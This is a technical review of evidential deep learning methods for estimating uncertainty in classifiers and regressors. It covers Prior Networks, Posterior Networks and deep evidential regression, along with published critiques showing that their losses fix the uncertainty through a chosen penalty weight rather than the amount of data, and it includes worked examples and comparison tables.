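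The loss probably explains why noisy but familiar images look more uncertain than unfamiliar ones. Suppose noise makes two classes indistinguishable, so that half of the similar images have the target Beta(99, 1) and the other half Beta(1, 99). The output with the lowest average loss is about Beta(0.21, 0.21), which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. Its mutual information is 0.46 nats, compared with 0.19 for the flat Beta(1, 1) for unfamiliar images.

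*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* swaps the two distributions in the divergence. The best output in the same example is then Beta(50, 50), which has a narrow peak at one half and correctly describes a familiar input with noisy labels.

### Counts from a density

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the training data. They also point out that nothing limits the total evidence a Prior Network assigns, so it can far exceed the number of training examples. Their method trains only on in-distribution data and calculates the evidence from how common similar examples are in the training data.

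An encoder network first converts the input x into a short list of features, z. For each class, a normalizing flow, which is a network that learns a probability density, estimates how densely that class's training examples cluster around z. If class k has N_k training examples, the Dirichlet parameter is

α_k = 1 + N_k p(z | k)

Suppose z is a single number and two classes have 1,000 examples each, normally distributed around −3 and 3 with a standard deviation of 1. At z = 3, the second class receives 399 counts and the first practically none, so the vacuity is 0.005. Halfway between the classes, at z = 0, each receives 4.4 counts and the vacuity is 0.18. At z = 10, neither class receives any, and the vacuity is 1.

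Each density integrates to one, so the counts for a class add up to N_k over the whole feature space. Charpentier and colleagues call this a "certainty budget", because a high density in one region leaves less for the others. An unfamiliar input therefore has little evidence if its features are far from those of the training examples. As with other distance-based methods, this fails if the encoder maps the input to features close to those of the training examples.

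The results aren't literal counts, because a density depends on the scale of the features. If the encoder multiplied every feature value in the example by ten, the classes would be just as easy to distinguish, but the result at the second class's centre would fall from 399 to 40.

Charpentier and colleagues compared their method with the reverse version of Prior Networks. They trained the networks on handwritten digits and used Japanese characters (KMNIST) and clothes (FashionMNIST) as the unfamiliar images. In some tests, they also left the pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of rescaling them to 0 to 1. Each score is the area under the precision–recall curve, out of 100, with the total evidence S as the signal.

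| Network | Characters | Clothes | Characters, unscaled | Clothes, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network trained with random noise | 53.8 | 72.2 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Prior Network trained with clothes | 78.1 | 100.0 | 9.1 | 87.5 |
| Posterior Network | 94.6 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Training the Prior Network on clothes let it detect them perfectly, but helped much less with characters and not at all with unscaled characters. On a dataset with 49 measurements per example, removing the density model from the Posterior Network reduced its score from 88.7 to 31.2.

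The results are weaker for photographs. Charpentier and colleagues trained networks with four different encoders on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. With all four encoders, the highest class probability detected these unfamiliar images better than the total evidence did. With the simplest encoder, the highest class probability scored 72.2 and the total evidence scored 57.7.

### Examples the network can't learn from

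Other researchers kept the original design and tried to fix its training. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, found that an evidential network with ReLU reached 36% accuracy on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, almost 40 percentage points below an ordinary softmax network.

They traced the problem to examples with no evidence for any class. Suppose a training picture of a dog has a score of −1 for dog and scores of −2 and −0.5 for the other two classes. ReLU turns all three into zero. Raising the dog score to −0.9 still gives zero evidence, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The picture's label then has no effect on the weights, although other examples may change the picture's scores. The penalty on wrong evidence can't help, because there is no wrong evidence to remove.

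The network often has the most to learn from these examples. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that new or ambiguous training inputs naturally fall into this region.

Smoother functions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Softplus, defined as log(1 + exp(score)), and the exponential function always return positive evidence, but their slopes approach zero as the score falls. Pandey and Yu prove that the exponential gives larger updates than softplus when all the scores are negative. The advantage is at most a factor of two, and it almost disappears for very negative scores. At a score of −5, the slope is 0.00674 for the exponential and 0.00669 for softplus.

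Their main fix is therefore to add the term −u log e_c to the loss, where e_c is the evidence for the correct class and u is the vacuity, treated as a constant. When the exponential function converts scores to evidence, log e_c equals the correct class's score, so the term pushes that score up in proportion to u. The push is strongest when there is no evidence and weakens as evidence accumulates.

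### Labels that hide ambiguity

A different complaint concerns pictures that could reasonably belong to two classes. Some handwritten fours look like nines, but the label says only "4", and training suppresses the evidence for "9". Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*, respond by giving each class's error a different weight. Apart from a variance term, their weighted squared error is

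Σ_k ψ′(α_k) (y_k − p_k)²

where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. The weight comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much the class probabilities reveal about a Dirichlet parameter. It falls as evidence grows. For the photograph with parameters (5, 2, 1), the weights are 0.22 for "dog", 0.64 for "wolf" and 1.64 for "cat". Errors on classes that already have evidence count for less, so a picture that contains both a dog and a cat can keep evidence for both. Since more evidence also lowers the weights, Deng and colleagues add a term that penalises excessive evidence.

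A network can learn that an image is ambiguous even if each training image has only one label. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so if similar images are labelled "4" half the time and "9" the other half, the best mean prediction is 50% for each. Training fails to capture this ambiguity when the network memorises individual labels, or when another part of the loss discourages evidence for the second class.

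Chen and colleagues note that Sensoy and colleagues wanted the penalty on wrong evidence to shrink the total evidence for examples that the network misclassifies, but the penalty applies to every training example. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues trained networks using the original method with and without the penalty.

| | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average evidence for the correct class | 283 | 1,123 |
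| Average evidence for the wrong classes | 1.7 | 49 |
| Average evidence on unfamiliar images | 29 | 471 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Detection of unfamiliar images | 82.3 | 84.5 |

Removing the penalty improved both accuracy and detection, but the network then assigned unfamiliar images an average of 471 units of evidence. With ten classes, that corresponds to a vacuity of only 0.02. Vacuity became better for ranking images but a much worse measure of how little the network knew. Chen and colleagues add that the penalty helped with noisy test images.

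They also object to the variance part of the loss, which rewards extra evidence even when the prediction stays the same. In the dog example, multiplying all the parameters by ten leaves the class probabilities unchanged but reduces the variance part from 0.059 to 0.007. Their first revision, R-EDL, drops this part and makes the prior weight adjustable. The later Re-EDL also drops the penalty on wrong evidence. The remaining loss is

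Σ_k (y_k − p_k)², with α_k = e_k + λ

where λ is the prior weight divided by the number of classes.

Chen and colleagues attribute the success of evidential networks to replacing softmax. Softmax gives the same probabilities for scores of (5, 3, 2) as for (0, −2, −3), because only the differences between scores matter. With softplus and λ = 1, the vacuity is 0.23 for the first set and 0.78 for the second. Chen and colleagues prefer softplus to the exponential because it grows slowly. As a score rises from 5 to 10, softplus evidence rises from 5 to 10, but exponential evidence rises from 148 to about 22,000. Pandey and Yu chose the exponential to address the opposite problem, helping the network learn from examples with too little evidence.

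The simplified loss raises a doubt about what vacuity adds. If all the evidence supports class c, then

1 − p_c = u (1 − 1/K)

When at most one class has evidence, vacuity is a rescaled version of the doubt in the class probability. The two can differ by more than scale only when several classes have evidence.

### A variational derivation

In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) disagree with removing the penalty and extend it to the correct class. They argue that the original loss lets the evidence for that class grow without limit, so the network learns to amplify features in general and may output strong evidence when given random noise.

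Their derivation treats the class probabilities as an unknown quantity with a uniform Dirichlet prior. Variational inference approximates a posterior by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the data. Here the approximation is the Dirichlet distribution that the network outputs, and maximising the bound amounts to minimising

expected squared error + β · KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

The divergence now includes the correct class. For the photograph of a dog, it is 1.02, compared with 0.265 under the original penalty. The constant β controls how strongly the loss discourages evidence, and Tang and colleagues choose its value using validation data.

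The idea is less new than the paper suggests. Charpentier and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that their loss was a variational bound with a uniform Dirichlet prior, although they used logarithmic loss and weighted the regularising term by only 0.00001.

Tang and colleagues also limit the evidence directly. The last layer compares the direction of the input's features with a learned direction for each class:

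e_k = softplus( γ (cos_k − m) )

Here cos_k is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and γ and m are learned parameters. If γ = 10 and m = 0.5, identical directions give 5.0 units of evidence and perpendicular directions give 0.007. Scaling up the features does not change the evidence, which should help with images that produce abnormally strong features. But an unfamiliar image whose features point in a familiar direction would still receive full evidence.

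Tang and colleagues also claim to prove that adding exactly one to the evidence is optimal. They derive an upper limit on the expected loss for new data, and this limit rises with the prior parameters. But they require those parameters to be at least 1, so their optimal value is the smallest one they allow. Without this requirement, even smaller values would give a lower limit by the same formula.

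In their experiments, each network was trained on either CIFAR-10 photographs or microscope images of blood cells, then tested on three unfamiliar datasets. The detection scores below give the probability, in per cent, that an unfamiliar image has higher uncertainty than a familiar one, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Detection, CIFAR-10 | Detection, blood cells |
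|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.9 | 79.2 | 43.7 |
| Original evidential network | 82.0 | 81.7 | 29.9 |
| Fisher-information variant | 87.3 | 84.8 | 50.8 |
| Re-EDL | 90.1 | 88.3 | 56.6 |
| NatPN, a later posterior network | 86.5 | 85.4 | 64.8 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 91.1 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| Variational version | 92.3 | 89.7 | 75.3 |

The paper's CIFAR-10 averages for Re-EDL and the variational version, 89.6 and 91.3, do not match the individual scores it lists, so the table gives recalculated averages.

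On CIFAR-10, the more accurate methods also tended to detect unfamiliar images better, so some of the variational version's small lead may come from better classification. The blood-cell results are more convincing because NatPN, the Fisher-information variant, the ensemble and the variational version were all between 89% and 90.3% accurate, yet the variational version was at least ten points better at detection than the other three. The original evidential network did much worse than chance at detection, usually assigning less uncertainty to pictures of other tissues and organs than to the blood cells it was trained on.

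### Evidence for numerical predictions

For numerical outcomes, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, replace the Dirichlet distribution with a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. It describes uncertainty about both the mean μ and the variance σ² of a normal distribution. The network has four outputs, γ, υ, α and β, which mean that

- σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β
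- μ follows a normal distribution with mean γ and variance σ²/υ

The prediction is γ. As with the law of total variance, the average noise variance measures aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the mean measures epistemic uncertainty:

aleatoric = β / (α − 1)

epistemic = β / (υ (α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by υ, which acts as a number of observations. If a network forecasts a parcel's delivery time with γ = 3 days, υ = 4, α = 3 and β = 4, the aleatoric variance is 2 and the epistemic variance is 0.5.

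Averaging over all plausible means and variances turns the prediction into a Student's t-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. It has centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and a squared width of

w² = β (1 + υ) / (υ α)

The main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the density that this distribution gives to the observed value y. Amini and colleagues could not copy the classifier's penalty, because the divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. They instead penalise evidence in proportion to the error, with a constant λ that the user chooses:

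penalty = λ |y − γ| (2υ + α)

On nine standard datasets, the method matched or beat dropout and ensembles on the logarithmic score, within statistical error. It was also about three to four times as fast as either on most of them. Schreck, Gagne and colleagues applied it to energy flows at the Earth's surface in *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), and used an evidential classifier to predict rain, snow, sleet or freezing rain. They report accuracy comparable to standard methods, with less computation than ensembles. Evidential regression can suffer from vanishing gradients too. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the network stops learning from examples in regions of very high uncertainty, and adds a term to the loss to prevent this.

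### Why the data don't determine the split

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, identified a more basic fault. The data affect the main loss only through the t-distribution, which has three parameters, but the network has four outputs. Different sets of outputs can therefore produce the same prediction. The three rows below describe the same forecast for the parcel, with a centre of 3 days, 6 degrees of freedom and a squared width of 1.67.

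| υ | α | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty per day of error, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.0495 | 0.025 | 2.475 | 3.02 |

The total variance is 2.5 in every row, but the first row attributes most of it to noise and the last attributes almost all of it to ignorance. No number of deliveries could show which row was right, because all three predict the same distribution of delivery times. The penalty does differ between rows, but it is always lower for a smaller υ, so a perfectly trained network would attribute all its uncertainty to ignorance, even after seeing a million parcels. The tests on nine datasets could not reveal this, because the logarithmic score depends only on the overall predicted distribution.

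In practice, training stops before υ reaches zero. Meinert and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments, training 50 networks on 1,000 points each from a noisy cubic curve between −4 and 4. As Amini and colleagues had reported, the epistemic estimate was high outside the training range. But the aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7, although the true noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere.

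Meinert and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate within the training range largely reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. The penalty pushes υ down in proportion to the current error, so υ falls furthest where errors are large in the first few epochs. They conclude that the method is a heuristic whose epistemic values are meaningful only relative to one another. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) suggests, based on the same analysis, that the method's success is probably an accidental result of optimisation.

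They propose the width w as the measure of noise and 1/√υ as the measure of ignorance. They also divide the error in the penalty by w, so that noisy regions don't automatically appear unfamiliar. In a test where the noise level changed halfway along the input range, this removed more of the noise from the epistemic estimate.

The first change works well for noise, since w is 1.29 days in all three rows of the parcel table and was close to the true value of 3 in the cubic experiment. The likelihood still does not determine the measure of ignorance, 1/√υ, which is 0.5, 2 and 10 in the three rows.

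## What evidential losses teach a network

An evidential network should output a large Dirichlet strength S where it has learned a lot and a small one where it has learned little. But its training data contain only inputs and labels, such as a picture labelled "dog", and no target values for S. The training signal for S therefore has to come from the loss.

Suppose one network learns from 10 tosses of a coin, 8 of them heads, and another from 10,000 tosses, 8,000 of them heads. The loss gives each output one value if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and training minimises the average over the tosses. Both networks therefore minimise the same quantity:

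0.8 × (loss after heads) + 0.2 × (loss after tails)

The same output minimizes the loss for the ten tosses and for the ten thousand. Bayes' rule, starting from a flat prior, gives Beta(9,3) in the first case and Beta(8001,2001) in the second, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.004. No loss of this form can produce both distributions unless it changes with the number of examples. In practice, the two outputs may still differ, because training can stop before the loss reaches its minimum.

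### Why the averaged loss favours certainty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) attribute the difficulty to a lack of suitable training data. Each label is a random draw from the true class probabilities, so a network can estimate those probabilities from many labels. Learning a second-order distribution in the same way would require draws from that distribution, each giving different class probabilities for the same input. Such draws can't exist, because the true probabilities at a given input are fixed.

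Many evidential losses instead average an ordinary loss over the network's second-order distribution. For the coin above, the average logarithmic losses for three outputs with the same mean are as follows.

| Output | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.555 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.505 |
| All belief on exactly 0.8 | 0.500 |

Concentrating the distribution always lowers the loss. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss, such as the logarithmic loss or squared error, is never higher at the average prediction than it is on average over the predictions. Without a further penalty, the best output is therefore a point mass, which puts all the belief on a single value, whether the data contain ten tosses or ten thousand.

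### The penalty, and an error in a proof

To prevent this collapse, evidential losses usually include a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a flat Dirichlet distribution. In 2022, Bengs and colleagues examined whether such a loss could meet two requirements: uncertainty should fall, on average, as the number of examples grows, and the output should converge to a point mass at the true probabilities with unlimited data. They stated in three theorems that the first requirement fails without a penalty, because the output is a point mass from the start, that it also fails if λ is positive but too small, and that the second requirement fails if λ is too large.

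*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, a 2024 paper by Maohao Shen and colleagues, argues that the proofs of the last two contain an error. The proofs set the differential entropy of a point mass to 0, when it should be minus infinity. The veteran's curve for the fair coin, with a standard deviation of 0.005, has an entropy of −3.9 nats, and a curve a hundred times narrower has an entropy of −8.5 nats. The entropy falls without limit as the curve shrinks to a point. The penalty on a point mass is therefore infinite, so a point mass can't be the best output for any positive λ.

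The theorem about small λ is therefore wrong. The conclusion about large λ holds in a stronger form, because the second requirement fails for every positive λ. Without a penalty, the best output is a point mass after any number of examples, but with a penalty it never becomes a point mass.

The 2022 paper also includes a simulation that seems to show the opposite. With a fair coin, squared error and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best output fell from 7.4 bits after 10 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, where a flat curve has about 10 bits. But for λ of 0.1 or more, the figures depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. Adding the penalty once to the total loss, as in ordinary Bayesian inference, produces this pattern. The paper's definition adds the penalty once for every toss, so the number of tosses cancels out. The simulation therefore seems to have used a different loss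 from the one in the theorems.

### Can any loss reward an honest report?

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Ideally, a similar rule for second-order distributions would give forecasters the best expected score for reporting the distribution they actually hold.

A short argument shows why this can't work with labels alone. Someone with a second-order distribution Q expects class k with probability m_k, the mean of Q. If L(R, k) is the loss for reporting the distribution R when the outcome is k, the expected loss is

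Σ_k m_k L(R, k)

which depends on Q only through its mean. The veteran and the newcomer both expect heads half the time, so every possible report has the same expected loss for both of them. If the veteran's spike is the best report for the veteran, it is just as good for the newcomer. No loss can make the honest report the only best one for both people.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) reach a similar conclusion with a longer argument. They call a second-order loss proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, and they state that no loss meeting either of two sets of conditions is proper. The first set describes continuous losses that are lower exactly when the report's mean gives the actual outcome a higher probability. The second describes losses that are sometimes lower for a flatter report than for a better-aimed one. They state a similar theorem for numerical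 outcomes and argue that it applies to Amini and colleagues' loss for evidential regression. They acknowledge that the two sets don't cover every loss, and conclude only that there "seems to be no" suitable one.

The first part of the theorem for classes is too strong. With two classes, squared error applied to the mean of the report meets the first set of conditions, and the honest report minimises it. But every other report with the same mean does equally well, so this loss is proper only in a weak sense. It can't single out the honest belief because it doesn't determine how concentrated the report should be.

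Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and therefore needs a prior, which will affect the result. Their argument applies to losses that compare a report with labels. As Shen and colleagues point out, the argument doesn't rule out training a network to copy a second-order distribution from another source, such as the predictions of several separately trained models.

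### Comparison with retrained networks

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose comparing evidential networks with a "reference distribution", which needs no prior. This is the spread of predictions for one input when an ordinary network is trained many times, each time on a new training set of the same size. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.13 with 10 tosses and 0.013 with 1,000. An evidential network trained on a single dataset should ideally output a distribution close to the reference distribution.

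The reference distribution depends on the architecture, the loss and the training procedure, so Jürgens and colleagues don't regard it as the one true measure of ignorance. It can also be far too narrow. If a coin has two heads, every set of three tosses gives three heads, and the estimated probability of heads is always 100%. The reference distribution then has no spread, although three tosses are weak evidence that a coin never lands tails.

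They compare it with two families of evidential loss. An "inner" loss averages the class probabilities and then scores the average, as in log S − log α_c. An "outer" loss scores each set of class probabilities and then averages the scores, as in the table above.

Without a penalty, inner losses for classification have no unique solution. Beta(8,2) and Beta(80,20) have the same mean and therefore the same loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either one. Evidential regression has the same problem, since different outputs can produce the same forecast. Counts, such as the number of calls a helpline receives in an hour, are an exception. The usual model combines a Poisson distribution for the count with a gamma distribution over its rate, and each gamma distribution gives a different forecast. The solution is therefore unique, but it is the gamma distribution that best fits the scatter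 of the counts, and it need not reflect how many hours of data were available. For outer losses, a point mass is again a solution.

Adding a penalty makes these problems easier to solve, but the penalty's weight, λ, is arbitrary. Jürgens and colleagues show that minimising a loss with a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone under a limit on the total penalty. They call this limit an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples, and λ determines its size. They prove that for any process, some value of λ makes the output differ from the reference distribution at some input. This result is fairly weak, because it leaves open whether another value would make the two match at every input.

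Their simulation shows how large the differences can be. For an input x, the probability of a positive label was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, where this probability ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. The networks had two hidden layers and trained for 5,000 epochs on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. To estimate the reference distribution, the researchers drew 100 training sets of each size and trained an ordinary network on each. They compared the results with those of evidential networks at inputs from 0 to 1, so half of the test range contained no training data.

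With an outer loss and no penalty, the 95% bands were so narrow they almost disappeared. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference bands, especially where there were no data. The inner loss gave wider bands in the run shown, but another run on the same data could give very different ones. No value of λ tried from 0 to 0.5 brought the outputs consistently close to the reference distribution.

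In a second experiment, Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples with different starting weights. With the outer loss and no penalty, the Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs, as expected if the best output is a point mass. With the inner loss, the parameters varied widely from one network to another. The penalty slowed the growth under the outer loss and reduced the variation under the inner loss.

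### The exact target

Shen and colleagues go further and calculate what a large group of these losses teaches. Let η be the vector of true class probabilities at some input, Q the network's second-order distribution, and α_0 the prior parameters, usually all equal to 1. With logarithmic loss, the average over many labels at that input is

E_Q[−Σ_k η_k log θ_k] + λ KL(Q ‖ Dir(α_0))

The divergence is the average of log Q(θ) − log Dir(θ; α_0) over Q. If we take λ outside the brackets and write ν for 1/λ, the loss becomes

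λ E_Q[ log Q(θ) − log( Dir(θ; α_0) · Π_k θ_k^(νη_k) ) ]

A Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the θ_k, so multiplying it by θ_k^(νη_k) simply adds νη_k to the parameter for class k. Apart from a constant factor, the product inside the logarithm is therefore another Dirichlet density, and the loss equals

λ KL( Q ‖ Dir(α_0 + νη) ) + constant

This is lowest when the network outputs Dir(α_0 + νη) exactly. The number of training examples doesn't appear in this target.

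Suppose there are two classes, with η = (0.8, 0.2) and λ = 0.01. Then ν is 100, and the target is Dir(1 + 80, 1 + 20), or Dir(81, 21). Its strength is 102, so the vacuity is 2/102, or about 0.02, whether the training data contain a hundred similar examples or a million. The table shows how the target changes with λ. The last two columns give the two parts of the entropy split, in nats. The true entropy, computed from η, is 0.500.

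| λ | Target | Vacuity | Probability of class 1 | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dir(1.8, 1.2) | 0.67 | 0.600 | 0.534 | 0.139 |
| 0.1 | Dir(9, 3) | 0.17 | 0.750 | 0.523 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | Dir(81, 21) | 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.504 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | Dir(8001, 2001) | 0.0002 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.00005 |

Both kinds of uncertainty depend on a setting the user chose before training. Here, that setting changes aleatoric uncertainty only slightly, but epistemic uncertainty varies by a factor of almost 3,000.

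The second and last rows are the Bayesian answers for the two coins at the start of this section. Setting λ to 0.1 gives the right distribution for 10 tosses, and setting it to 0.0001 gives the right one for 10,000. In general, λ should be one divided by the number of observations, which amounts to applying the prior once to the whole dataset instead of once per example. Bengs and colleagues suggested in 2022 that λ could shrink as the data grow, but objected that someone outside the network would then control its uncertainty. We can count the tosses of a coin, but for a photograph we would need the number of sufficiently similar training pictures, which the network was supposed to estimate.

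Shen and colleagues show that several losses with different justifications share this target, including the reverse loss for Prior Networks, the loss for Posterior Networks, and variational losses that use the logarithmic loss and the full divergence. For Posterior Networks, the λ of 0.00001 that Charpentier and colleagues used implies a target of 100,000 notional observations for every familiar picture, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures.

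With squared error, the target is also independent of the sample size, but it isn't a Dirichlet distribution and has no simple formula. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the original penalty of Sensoy and colleagues, which leaves out evidence for the correct class, or the Fisher-information variant. But the two-coin argument applies to any loss that treats each example the same way regardless of the dataset's size.

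The theorem assumes a perfectly flexible network that minimises the loss on unlimited data, and real training falls short of this. Shen and colleagues found the same failure in practice when they trained four kinds of evidential network on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data. Accuracy on test images rose with more data, but the average mutual information stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimates changed with λ, as the formula predicts.

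### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Despite these results, evidential networks often detect unfamiliar inputs well. Shen and colleagues argue that this is because the networks are really out-of-distribution detectors, and that the Dirichlet distribution is mainly a convenient way to express the score.

They compare Prior Networks with an earlier detection method that uses an "energy", defined as minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of a classifier's scores. That method trains the classifier to predict labels correctly while giving familiar inputs a low energy and unfamiliar ones a high energy. A Prior Network is trained in almost the same way, with −log S as the energy. Training pushes S towards about ν for familiar inputs and towards the number of classes, K, for unfamiliar ones. In both methods, the user chooses the two target levels.

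If this account is right, a wider gap between the two levels should help detection. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and tested them on four unfamiliar datasets. Smaller values generally worked better. A value of 0.0001 gives every familiar image a target of about 10,000 observations. This target helps separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but it does not correspond to an actual number of observations.

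They also replaced the evidential loss with the squared difference between log α and log(α_0 + νy), where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This loss has no Bayesian justification, but on artificial data with three clusters of points, it produced much the same uncertainty maps as the original losses. Whether a network could recognise empty regions depended more on its use of unfamiliar training examples or a density model than on the loss. A network with neither couldn't tell the clusters from the space around them.

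That last result exposes a gap in the comparison with energy methods. If the training data contain no unfamiliar examples, nothing in the loss lowers S for unfamiliar inputs, so the network's output for them depends on how it extrapolates. On real photographs, the two additions did not clearly outperform a simpler network. The benefit of unfamiliar training examples depended heavily on the architecture, and the density models could do badly even with a moderate number of features.

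### A different name for the same quantity

In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), Liu and colleagues accept that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with more data, but they still give it a Bayesian interpretation. Ordinary updating adds one to a class's parameter for each observed label. In a generalised form, one raises the probability of the label to a power τ, which adds τ instead:

Dir(α_0) becomes Dir(α_0 + τy)

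The penalty's weight λ is 1/τ, so with λ = 0.01, each label counts as 100 observations. The network then learns to predict the resulting parameters from the input.

On this account, vacuity measures what Malinin and Gales called distributional uncertainty. Liu and colleagues use "epistemic" only for uncertainty about the weights. An evidential network uses a single setting of the weights, so it doesn't represent that uncertainty, and we shouldn't expect its vacuity to behave like the spread of a posterior.

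In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs altered with snow, noise, brightness changes and pixelation, vacuity, mutual information and the variance of the class probabilities rose together as the damage became more severe. Disagreement within an ensemble followed a different pattern. The agreement among the three measures is weak evidence, because they all come from the same Dirichlet distribution and depend strongly on S. The contrast with the ensemble is more informative, because it shows that vacuity can't simply stand in for uncertainty about the weights.

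Calling vacuity "distributional uncertainty" is less misleading, but it doesn't make the number's meaning clearer. Malinin and Gales defined distributional uncertainty as uncertainty caused by a mismatch between training and test inputs. In the Dir(81, 21) example there is no such mismatch, yet the vacuity is 0.02 because λ is 0.01.

Liu and colleagues also vary τ during training according to the total strength accumulated over the epochs, which they interpret as an effective sample size. But this quantity grows with the length of training and is not a count of the data. The method can still detect unfamiliar images well. When vacuity was used to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers, the area under the precision–recall curve was 92.6 out of 100, compared with 79.1 for the original evidential network and 85.0 for R-EDL. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, R-EDL did better, with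 87.7 against 85.4.

### Softmax as a special case

In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) examine how much the Dirichlet distribution contributes to the loss by comparing the average loss over the distribution with a "plug-in" loss, the loss at its mean. For smooth losses such as squared error, they prove that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(S + 1). A similar result holds for logarithmic loss if the mean probability of the correct class isn't too close to zero.

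For the dog photograph, with parameters (5, 2, 1), the average logarithmic loss is 0.510 and the plug-in loss is 0.470. Multiplying the parameters by ten reduces the average loss to 0.474 and leaves the plug-in loss unchanged. Once S is large, the average loss has little influence on its value, and the plug-in loss may have none.

An ordinary softmax classifier can also be treated as outputting a Dirichlet distribution. If we define the Dirichlet parameters as α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is the score for class k, the distribution's mean is exactly the softmax output. But the labels don't determine the strength S, which is the sum of the α_k. The scores (5, 3, 2) and (0, −2, −3) have the same loss, but their strengths are 176 and 1.2. Hayta and colleagues present the result as support for simpler training. It also strengthens the criticism of evidential networks, because it shows how little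 of their S comes from fitting the labels.

They tested several versions on Google Speech Commands, a set of recordings of 30 spoken words. For each network, they rejected predictions whose uncertainty was above a threshold, chosen so that 99.9% of the remaining predictions were correct. The table shows the percentage of all recordings for which the prediction was both accepted and correct, with entropy or vacuity as the measure of uncertainty.

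| Network and loss | Penalty | Entropy | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, plug-in | No | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax, plug-in | Yes | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential, average | No | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Evidential, average | Yes | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Evidential, plug-in | No | 83.6 | 83.6 |

The ordinary softmax network with entropy scored highest, although results varied considerably between training runs. The penalty made vacuity much more useful, as Hayta and colleagues note, but it wasn't essential, since the evidential network with the plug-in loss had no penalty and did as well with vacuity as with entropy.

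The equal scores in the last two rows suggest an explanation. If nearly all the evidence supports a single class, vacuity in these networks is roughly one minus the probability of that class, rescaled. It therefore ranks recordings in almost the same order as entropy and adds no information. The experiment doesn't show whether vacuity would help more on other datasets or unfamiliar inputs, because it tested neither.

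### When a ranking is enough

The most practical defence is that many applications only need to rank inputs by uncertainty. To pick out the hundred strangest pictures for a person to check, a system has to rank the pictures, but it doesn't have to measure how much more uncertain one is than another. Jürgens and colleagues themselves suggest that this explains the good results of evidential networks in detection.

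In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) model the probability that a user clicks on a search result as the probability that the user looks at its position, multiplied by the probability that the item there is attractive. The model learns a Beta distribution for each of these two probabilities. They prove that point masses maximise their training objective too, but defend the method as a useful heuristic, citing Meinert and colleagues. Stopping training early and adding an entropy penalty can keep the distributions from collapsing to point masses.

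In simulations with known click probabilities, their best version predicted clicks better than an ordinary model. They suspect that better starting values explain at least part of this gain. The best version's distributions for the five positions also lay around the true values, but this does not show that the distributions had the right width.

The defence works better for some rankings than for others. At the exact minimum of the losses that Shen and colleagues analysed, S is the same for every familiar input, so vacuity can't rank these inputs by how much the network has learned about them. Any useful differences between them must come from training that doesn't reach the minimum. Vacuity is more promising for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the target for S doesn't apply to them, but success depends on the features and how the network extrapolates.

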